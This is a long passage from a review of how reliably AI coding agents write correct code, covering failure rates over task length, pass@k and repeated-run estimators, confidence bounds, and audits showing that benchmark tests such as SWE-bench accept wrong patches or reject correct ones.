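The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent's failure rate stays constant over a long software task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he found that METR's data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. This is the compounding formula with human minutes in place of tokens. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Forethought's web version of the essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggests that the rate may be constant because a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt.

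Agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant error rate predicts. At a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview that would be 5.6 hours, but METR's curve gives 3.1 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6 it would be 3.9 hours, but the curve gives 70 minutes.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

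exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

λ sets the time scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord, who withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant rate implies a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 implies 31 seconds. METR's type of curve fits about as well as Hamilton's Weibull curve, but Ord reports that it gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. So the data don't establish how long a task these agents could complete 99% of the time.

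A falling curve also doesn't prove that the failure rate falls within a task. METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can flatten the curve by itself, as in the example with two token error rates. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for METR's type of curve. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for all four models in the table, tasks with constant or rising failure rates could have produced the whole curve. Zhao also simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant failure rate, and a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, which looks like a steep decline in the rate.

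Zhao proposed a better test that uses repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task of the same kind succeeds. If the rate falls during a task, the chance that both runs succeed will match the chance of success on a single task longer than two hours, and if the rate rises, on a task shorter than two hours.

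In METR's published runs, the matching length was not clearly above two hours for any model. For the best models on the current tasks, it was typically about 1.4 hours, which suggests a rising failure rate. But this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

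Even a clear result could mean either that errors build up within a task or that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by running the same software task at several lengths.

### Programs that an agent keeps extending

Another way to study length is to have an agent build on its own work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for 196 in all. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes, so an agent that builds the first version around Python alone will have to rewrite much of it. At each checkpoint the agent gets a new specification and the code it has written so far, but it never sees the tests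 or any record of its earlier conversation.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. The best, GPT-5.5, passed the core tests at 66.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the tests of new features and error handling at 28.1% of checkpoints, and at 14.8% when the tests from earlier checkpoints also counted. Every model failed at least one test on every problem.

Results worsened as the programs grew. Averaged over models, the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. The share that passed every new test fell from about 26% to 7%. This second measure excludes tests from earlier checkpoints, so old faults that break those tests can't explain its drop. But the last checkpoint requires different features from the first, which may be harder to build. The researchers could have tested this by giving a fresh agent well-written code and only the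 last specification, but they deliberately kept every agent on its own code. They also cite EvoClaw, which chained an agent's work across 98 milestones and found that pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

The structure of the code also deteriorated. Orlanski and colleagues measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity in functions with many branches, and found that it rose in 77% of runs. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Erosion grew five times as fast per checkpoint as per commit (a saved change) in 473 human projects, but a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a commit may change only a few lines.

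The experiment gives little support for blaming the failures on this disorder. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Such instructions gave the agents a cleaner start but generally didn't slow the later decline. Newer models may write better code to begin with. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, ran 13 current models on a collection of benchmarks that included SlopCodeBench and found that more capable models wrote more maintainable code.

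### Steps, minutes or tokens

These experiments measure length in different units, and each lets something else change along with it:

| Experiment | Unit of length | Held fixed | Changes along with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | Steps | Plan, knowledge and type of step | Amount of text and number of errors in the history |
| METR's horizons | Human minutes | Model and its tools | The task itself and its difficulty |
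| SlopCodeBench | Checkpoints | Project and model, with no earlier conversation | Features requested, size and state of the code |

The number of tokens is a poor measure of how much can go wrong in a large program, although it is easy to count and is needed to calculate the per-token error rate. Orlanski and colleagues classed 44% of the lines in agents' code as wasteful or duplicated, compared with 19% in the human projects. Such lines add tokens but do not necessarily add key tokens.

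Counting steps is a good way to measure length for a running sum, where every step is alike. But even there, accuracy changed when Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of steps fixed and grouped the words into larger or smaller turns, and the best grouping differed between model families. In real software, two correct plans for the same task can have different numbers of steps, so there may be no single step count to put into the formula.

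Almost any task can be measured by how long it takes a human, which makes human time the most practical unit for comparing models, but it doesn't translate evenly into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. For longer tasks, it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

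Measuring a task in minutes can also miss the kind of length over which errors compound. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could divide them up. That is sensible for measuring how well an agent sustains one piece of work, but errors also compound across separate problems if every answer has to be right, as they do across the many short functions of a large program.

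## Benchmark trials: from repeated runs to a reliability figure

Most evidence about how often models write working code comes from benchmarks, which measure the pass rate on a fixed set of tasks. Turning that rate into a claim such as "this model gets 99.9% of functions right" requires deciding whether the model must pass each task at least once or on every run, and testing it on enough separate tasks to support the number.

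### How a benchmark scores a function

HumanEval set the pattern for these benchmark trials in 2021. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* describes how software then runs the function in an isolated environment, where it has to pass all of the problem's tests (7.7 on average). Codex, the best-known model in that paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each.

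Models from 2025 score about 96%, so each fails only around six problems, which makes them hard to tell apart. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses the same scoring method for its main measure, and newer benchmarks mostly change the tasks. LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent contest problems, while SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix 500 reported issues in real software projects. The tests in these benchmarks can be wrong.

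### Three figures from the same ten runs

The same model can pass a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose it attempts a problem n times and passes c times. To estimate what would happen with k attempts, we can count the ways of choosing k runs from the n. C(n, k) is the number of possible choices, and C(n−c, k) is the number that contain only failures. This gives

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

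all-k pass rate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The HumanEval paper introduced this estimator for pass@k. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) added the all-k rate for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same kind of request correctly every time.

Take a problem with seven passes in ten runs, and let k be 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. One of them contains all three failures, and 35 contain only passes:

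| Figure | Value | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 70% | How often does a single attempt work? |
| pass@3 | 99% | How often does at least one of three attempts work, if a checker can find it? |
| all-3 pass rate | 29% | How often do three separate attempts all work? |

Pass@1 is the relevant figure for a function that a model writes once and a company then keeps, because the finished code doesn't change between uses. The all-k rate matters when software calls the model each time it needs code, for example to write a new database query for every customer. Pass@k assumes that something can recognise the working attempt, so on its own it is of little use for judging unchecked code.

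When p is estimated from a few runs, using 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead of counting underestimates pass@k on average, and using pᵏ overestimates the all-k rate. With p = 0.7 and k = 3, these formulas give 97% and 34%.

Applying these formulas to the average pass rate of a whole benchmark causes a much larger error. The HumanEval paper shows three problems that Codex had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of passing, an average of 36%. If every problem had a 36% chance, the rate of passing at least once in five tries (pass@5) would be 89%, and the rate of passing all five would be 0.6%. Calculating the rates for each problem and then averaging them gives 54% and 20%. Retries help less than you would expect from the average, and consistent success is more common, because many of the failures are concentrated on hard problems.

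Both estimators also require that the runs be interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that runs are interchangeable only if earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. An agent that edits a project must therefore start each run from a fresh copy of it.

### Passing once and passing every time

Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, measured the difference for single functions. They took the 100 newest freely available problems on LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and ran 16 models on each problem five times with each of two prompts. That made 16,000 runs. They define retry-free coverage as the share of problems on which all five runs pass, which is the all-5 pass rate. These are four of the results with the longer prompt:

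| Model | Runs that passed | Retry-free coverage | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 75.0% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.2% | 53.0% | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36.0% | 17.8 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32.0% | 2.4 |

The pass rate can't be lower than the coverage, so the interesting result is how much the gap between them varies. Qwen-Turbo has a small gap because it passes a given problem in nearly every run or fails it in nearly every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash passes many problems in some runs and fails them in others. Models that reason before answering didn't have smaller gaps once the researchers adjusted for accuracy, but the study included only four such models out of 16.

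Zhou and colleagues also report that coverage can reverse a ranking. GPT-4.1 passed slightly more runs than GPT-4.1-mini but had 2.5 points less coverage. This is weak evidence, because with the shorter prompt the two models passed equally often and GPT-4.1 had two points more coverage. On 100 problems, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Passing all five runs is still a lenient standard. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem on each run passes all five 59% of the time, so some of the "covered" problems would fail on a sixth or seventh run.

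The gap is wider for agents on longer tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three open models and two versions of the software around them. An agent built on DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. For a stronger agent, built on Devstral-2, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

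Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the runs identical. Rounding in parallel calculations and the way servers group requests can still change a token, and runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their text. Across all settings, the best and worst of ten passes through the 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an announced improvement of two points may be luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine passes through the benchmark and detecting a one-point gain about 36.

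More recent models can still be inconsistent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis rather than programming, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% every time. On another group, GPT-6 Astra was consistent, with each task solved either in all three attempts or in none.

### Small changes to the task

Repeating a prompt exactly reveals only one kind of inconsistency. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, looked for inconsistency between variants of the same question. Their benchmark, Turbulence, has 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or characters. One template asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list between two positions. Its variants differ only in those positions, so a programmer who can solve one can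 solve them all.

The researchers filled in each template in 100 ways and asked every variant five times, so a model gave 500 answers per template. They checked each answer with fixed tests and by comparing its results with a correct program's on random inputs. They tested 22 models, the newest from 2024, at their default temperature and at zero. None solved every variant of every template. These are the results for GPT-4o:

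| Result on a template | Default temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers correct | 13 | 26 |
| Every variant solved at least once, but not always | 26 | 10 |
| Some variants solved, others failed all five times | 19 | 21 |
| No correct answers | 2 | 3 |

Lowering the temperature doubled the number of perfect templates, mostly by removing occasional failures. It did not help with the roughly 20 templates where GPT-4o could solve some variants but never solved others. At temperature zero, the five answers are often near copies, so the model is more likely to fail all five. A benchmark that included only one variant of such a template could record a perfect result or a complete failure, depending on the numbers in that variant.

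Users also leave things out. In *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) made three altered versions of the descriptions in HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, and kept the tests the same. One version dropped a single requirement, such as "in ascending order" from a request to sort a matrix. Another used vaguer words, and the last had typing and formatting errors. Ten models then attempted each task once:

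| Change to the description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement missing | 7.9 to 15.3 points lower | 5.1 to 10.8 points lower |
| Vaguer wording | 1.3 to 12.2 points lower | 1.5 to 3.2 points lower |
| Typing and formatting errors | 3.7 points lower to 1.8 higher | 1.6 points lower to 0.5 higher |

Stronger models also failed more often when a requirement was missing. GPT-5-mini's score on HumanEval fell from 96.3% to 86.6%, so its failure rate more than tripled. Many of these failures reflect the ceiling Majumdar describes, which comes from missing context, rather than coding errors in the usual sense.

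The missing requirement made much less difference on LiveCodeBench, where changes ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 4.0. Akli and colleagues attribute this to the sample inputs and outputs in each problem, which often reveal the requirement that the text omits. Adding a few examples to a request may therefore improve the code's reliability more than polishing the wording.

Some of the original descriptions were incomplete too. A small model trained to spot defects flagged 33 of 197 unaltered MBPP descriptions, and three researchers agreed that 24 of those 33 lacked necessary information. A model's score on MBPP therefore partly measures how well it guesses what the problem's author intended.

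### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a model writes n functions for n different tasks and all of them work. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) traces this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

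| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 164 (all of HumanEval) | 1.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A perfect score on HumanEval would still be compatible with a failure rate of one in 55 functions. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, about 4,750 if one fails, and about 6,300 if two fail.

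A model can also meet the standard and fail the trial. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half of what the claim allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without an error. To pass routinely, a model needs a failure rate far below the claimed one, or a much longer trial that allows some errors.

A program of 50 independent functions needs about 99.8% reliability per function to work 90% of the time. Supporting a claim of 99.8% reliability takes roughly 1,500 trials without a failure, several times the number of tasks in most of the benchmarks discussed here.

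Testing one finished program on many inputs takes less computation than asking a model for many programs, but the same arithmetic applies to both. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran evaluations of a million samples on templates for school mathematics problems. On one template, the failure rate was 0.025% for a small open model from OpenAI, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An ordinary benchmark would have scored all three at or near 100%. Some combinations of model and template produced no failures, which put the rate below 0.00053%. But each of these figures covers only variants of a single template, so it provides no evidence about other kinds of problem.

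### Why repeated runs do not count as new tasks

The rule of three requires independent trials, and repeated runs of a task are not independent evidence about other tasks. The HumanEval paper drew 200 samples for each of its 164 problems, or 32,800 programs. If all of them had passed, the rule would put the upper bound on the failure rate for new tasks at 1.8%, based on the 164 problems, not below 0.01%, based on the 32,800 programs. Suppose the model always fails on 1% of similar tasks. A random set of 164 tasks has a 19% chance of including none of them, and then no number of repeated runs would reveal the weakness.

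Whether a coding agent succeeds depends strongly on the task. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range agent five times on 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time and failed one every time, and its results varied only on the other 16.

Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. With T tasks and R runs of each,

effective sample size = T × R / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, every run counts as a new trial. If ρ is 1, repeats add nothing. The figures that Zhou and colleagues give for Gemini 3.1 Pro imply a ρ of about 0.65. Its 500 runs on 100 problems therefore say about as much about new problems as 140 problems run once each. For Qwen-Turbo, with its all-or-nothing results, the equivalent is just over 100.

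A margin of error should account for the grouping of runs by task. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) draws whole tasks at random, with all their runs, and recalculates the result. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the interval from the spread of the results. Drawing single runs instead would make the interval too narrow.

Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring consistency, and they help separate real improvements from luck on a fixed set of tasks. But when the number of runs is limited, a new task gives better evidence about future work than another run of an old one. Even a thousand different tasks support a claim about future work only if they resemble that work.

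### Reliability measures for agents

A pass rate also leaves out how an agent fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car safety to propose twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar steps and cost a similar amount.
- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the instruction.
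- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are.

The score for consistency of results is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes in seven of ten runs scores 0.16. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with only five runs it averages 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly into passes and failures.

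The Princeton researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose substantially over this period, while the overall reliability score rose only a little. Calibration improved and the newest models broke fewer rules, but consistency hardly changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with simulated tool failures. Rephrasing an instruction caused more trouble, which is surprising because the task stays the same.

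Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so these results don't mean that agents fail as often as they did in 2024. An agent that always fails the same 40% of tasks is as consistent as one that always fails the same 5%, but anyone who wants to use their work without review would much prefer the second. The overall score also leaves out safety, which the researchers report separately because rare disasters could be lost in an average.

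The evidence comes from general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks (the original set had 50, but 24 contained errors). It includes no coding benchmark, so whether coding agents show the same pattern is an open question, though the SWE-bench runs suggest that inconsistency is common among them too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the same four groups and adds recoverability and governability for agents that change outside systems or keep a memory.

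The measures matter most when nobody reviews the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own. If its failures were predictable, a company could send those tasks to a person and automate the rest.

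## Audits and expert reviews: how often passing code is still wrong

Flawed tests can make a benchmark score too high by passing wrong programs, or too low by failing correct programs over requirements that were not in the task description. To measure these errors, researchers have written stricter tests, asked software project maintainers to review passing code, and audited the benchmark tasks.

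### Stricter tests for short functions

HumanEval tests each function on only a handful of inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds more. ChatGPT read a correct solution to each task and suggested about 30 difficult inputs. Software then created more inputs by making small changes to these, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. To pass, a program had to give the same output as the correct solution on every input. The researchers counted an average of 9.6 tests per task in the original benchmark and 764 in the expanded one.

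For one task, ChatGPT had to write a function that returns the elements two lists share, in sorted order. Its program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python type that keeps no order. The program passed the original tests because the elements happened to come out in order on the test inputs.

Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%. Converting such percentages into numbers of tasks gives the false acceptance rate of the original tests, if we treat every program that failed the stricter tests as wrong:

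| Model | Passed original tests | Passed stricter tests | Wrong programs that the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama (34 billion parameters) | 85 of 164 | 70 of 164 | 15 of 94 (16%) |
| ChatGPT | 120 of 164 | 104 of 164 | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| GPT-4 | 145 of 164 | 125 of 164 | 20 of 39 (51%) |

The same tests accepted a much larger share of GPT-4's wrong programs than of the other two models', probably because GPT-4's were closer to being right. GPT-4 wrote a third fewer wrong programs than ChatGPT, but the residual error rate was nearly the same (14% against 13%). A test suite's false acceptance rate measured with one model may therefore not hold for a better one.

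Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One was supposed to recognise valid dates, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject 31 December. EvalPlus would have failed correct programs if it had taken its expected answers from that solution, so the researchers rewrote the reference solutions first.

### Stricter tests for real software

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a project's code and a report of a problem, and writes a set of changes to the code, called a patch. The agent never sees the tests, which come from the project. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken. Engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier collection and kept 500, all from 12 open-source Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that an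 experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour each, and that nearly half come from Django, a web framework.

Developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests don't necessarily distinguish right fixes from wrong ones in general. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened them in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for code that was relevant to the fix but that the existing tests never ran. Then it created plausible but wrong patches and wrote a new test for each patch that still passed.

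Thirty leading agents produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In one task, Django had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it passed 25 patches that would have failed if the password had been a number.

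Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. Faulty logic accounted for 47 and incomplete fixes for 35. Only one had an off-by-one error like the fault in `running_totals`, and six more mishandled a boundary. Most wrong patches that passed the original tests were therefore based on a wrong or incomplete idea, and an agent would have to change more than one token to repair them.

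The 19.8% may be too high, because stronger tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details of the original developer's solution. They corrected those tests before counting rejections. Leaving out the 53 tasks would lower the number of rejections to 1,683, or 15%.

Even the corrected tests are open to dispute. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) checked 60 Django patches that the stronger tests reject and 30 that they accept against written rules. They reclassified eight of the 60 as correct and three of the 30 as wrong. For 32 of the resulting 55 wrong patches, an AI model judged that the problem report may not require what the failing test checks. So at most 23 of the 60 rejected patches are clearly wrong. If the same proportion held for all 2,184 rejections, about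 8% of passing patches would be clearly wrong instead of 20%, though Django may not be typical.

Another audit, PatchDiff, used a different method and also arrived at about 8%. It examined 877 passing patches from three systems, and is one of several audits compared in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). SWE-bench runs only a selection of each project's tests. When the PatchDiff researchers ran all of them, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They also generated inputs on which 260 patches behaved differently from the human fix. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. For many patches, nobody had specified what the code should do on the inputs that revealed the difference.

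*SecProbe* (2026) reports that an expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing security patches incomplete. The expert reviewed only patches on which two automatic ratings disagreed strongly, so the real number could be higher.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to merge, can also reject a patch that works. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (software testing) reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks and came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and asked them to accept it or request changes, much as they would in their normal work.

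Of the 296 patches, 265 passed the tests. For the main comparison, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with decisions that their project made years ago. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Merge rates were on average 24 points lower than test pass rates after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. The two gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment.

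The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap also differed between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Disagreement between reviewers is normal in code review. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

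A rejection doesn't always mean that the code is wrong. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch failed to solve the problem or had a bug, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. All of these reasons except poor quality mean that the tests accepted wrong code. A poorly written patch may still do exactly what its specification requires, and style may matter less if no person will ever read the code.

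METR charts these reasons for each model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. Fewer of Claude Opus 4's patches failed the tests, and more fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. The 24-point gap therefore includes both wrong code and working code that maintainers wouldn't want, so the residual error rate must be lower than the rejection rate.

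The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review. So METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't satisfy maintainers, and it suspects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The tasks were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines, while an earlier and smaller comparison by METR (2025) used changes of more than 500 lines. No model in the study was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do much better.

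The closest thing to a newer replication is FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026. According to Hyrax (2026), more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects turned their standards for merging code into grading criteria. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on the hardest group of tasks, met them 13.4% of the time. This figure can't update the gap METR found, because it covers only the hardest tasks and doesn't compare merge decisions with test results for the same patches. But it suggests that models still had difficulty meeting maintainers' standards in mid-2026.

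Maintainers miss errors too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes that coding agents wrote and maintainers merged. Nine either gave no significant speedup or slowed the software down, and nearly half changed the software's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover.

AI reviewers could not reliably replace the maintainers either. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review the 90 Django patches at three levels of effort. All nine combinations of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, and on average they rejected 9% of the correct ones. If 20% of incoming patches are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 45% of those and rejects 9% of the correct ones, about 11% of the patches it accepts will still be wrong.

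### Tests that reject correct patches

METR found little sign that tests often reject good code. Its maintainers reviewed a non-random sample of 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of tasks where such errors were most likely, 138 that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may include more faulty ones. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of all tasks were faulty, after inspecting 40 that none of the five best systems had solved.

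In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem under any other function name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One such task came from a change that fixed three problems in a mathematics library. Its description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

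### Contamination

If 82 tasks are close to impossible, scores should level off at around 84%. The best score was already 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI attributes this to contamination, meaning that the model saw the tasks or their solutions during training. The 12 projects are public, and model developers train on public code.

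For one of the 31 tasks, the tests required an option named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added an option with this name around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the benchmark. GPT-5.2-Chat reproduced the code change from a human-written fix after a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and solution from the task's identification number alone.

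Contamination and weak tests both raise scores, but Wu and colleagues stress that they are separate problems. A new task can still have weak tests, and even excellent tests can't detect that a model remembered the answer. A remembered patch may be correct, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a company's private code, which it has never seen.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and seemed less contaminated. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers independently reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review found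 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The faults fall into four groups, which don't all push the score in the same direction:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct patches fail because they differ from the original developer's solution | Too low |
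| Incomplete description | Tests check requirements that the agent couldn't reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete patches pass | Too high |
| Misleading description | The agent builds what the description suggests, and the tests expect something else | Too low |

A score of 80.3% means that models passed many of the broken tasks, so it may not understate their ability even though three of the four faults lower the score. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound. A model that solved all of those would still need 14.4 points from broken tasks to reach 80.3%. In 9.4% of tasks, the engineers named low coverage as the main fault more often than any other, so at least five points must come from tasks with other main faults. Models may have guessed the unstated requirements from nearby code or remembered them from training.

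The true rate of low coverage is probably above 9.4%, because OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes a weak test is not recorded as a failure. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

VentureBeat reported that the data company Datacurve also audited SWE-bench Pro and judged about a third of the verdicts it reviewed to be wrong. Datacurve has an interest in this result because it offers a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks written from scratch, with hand-written graders that check a program's behavior rather than its implementation. Using new tasks should reduce contamination, and grading behavior should reduce how often correct alternative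 solutions are rejected.

### What a pass rate of 80% means

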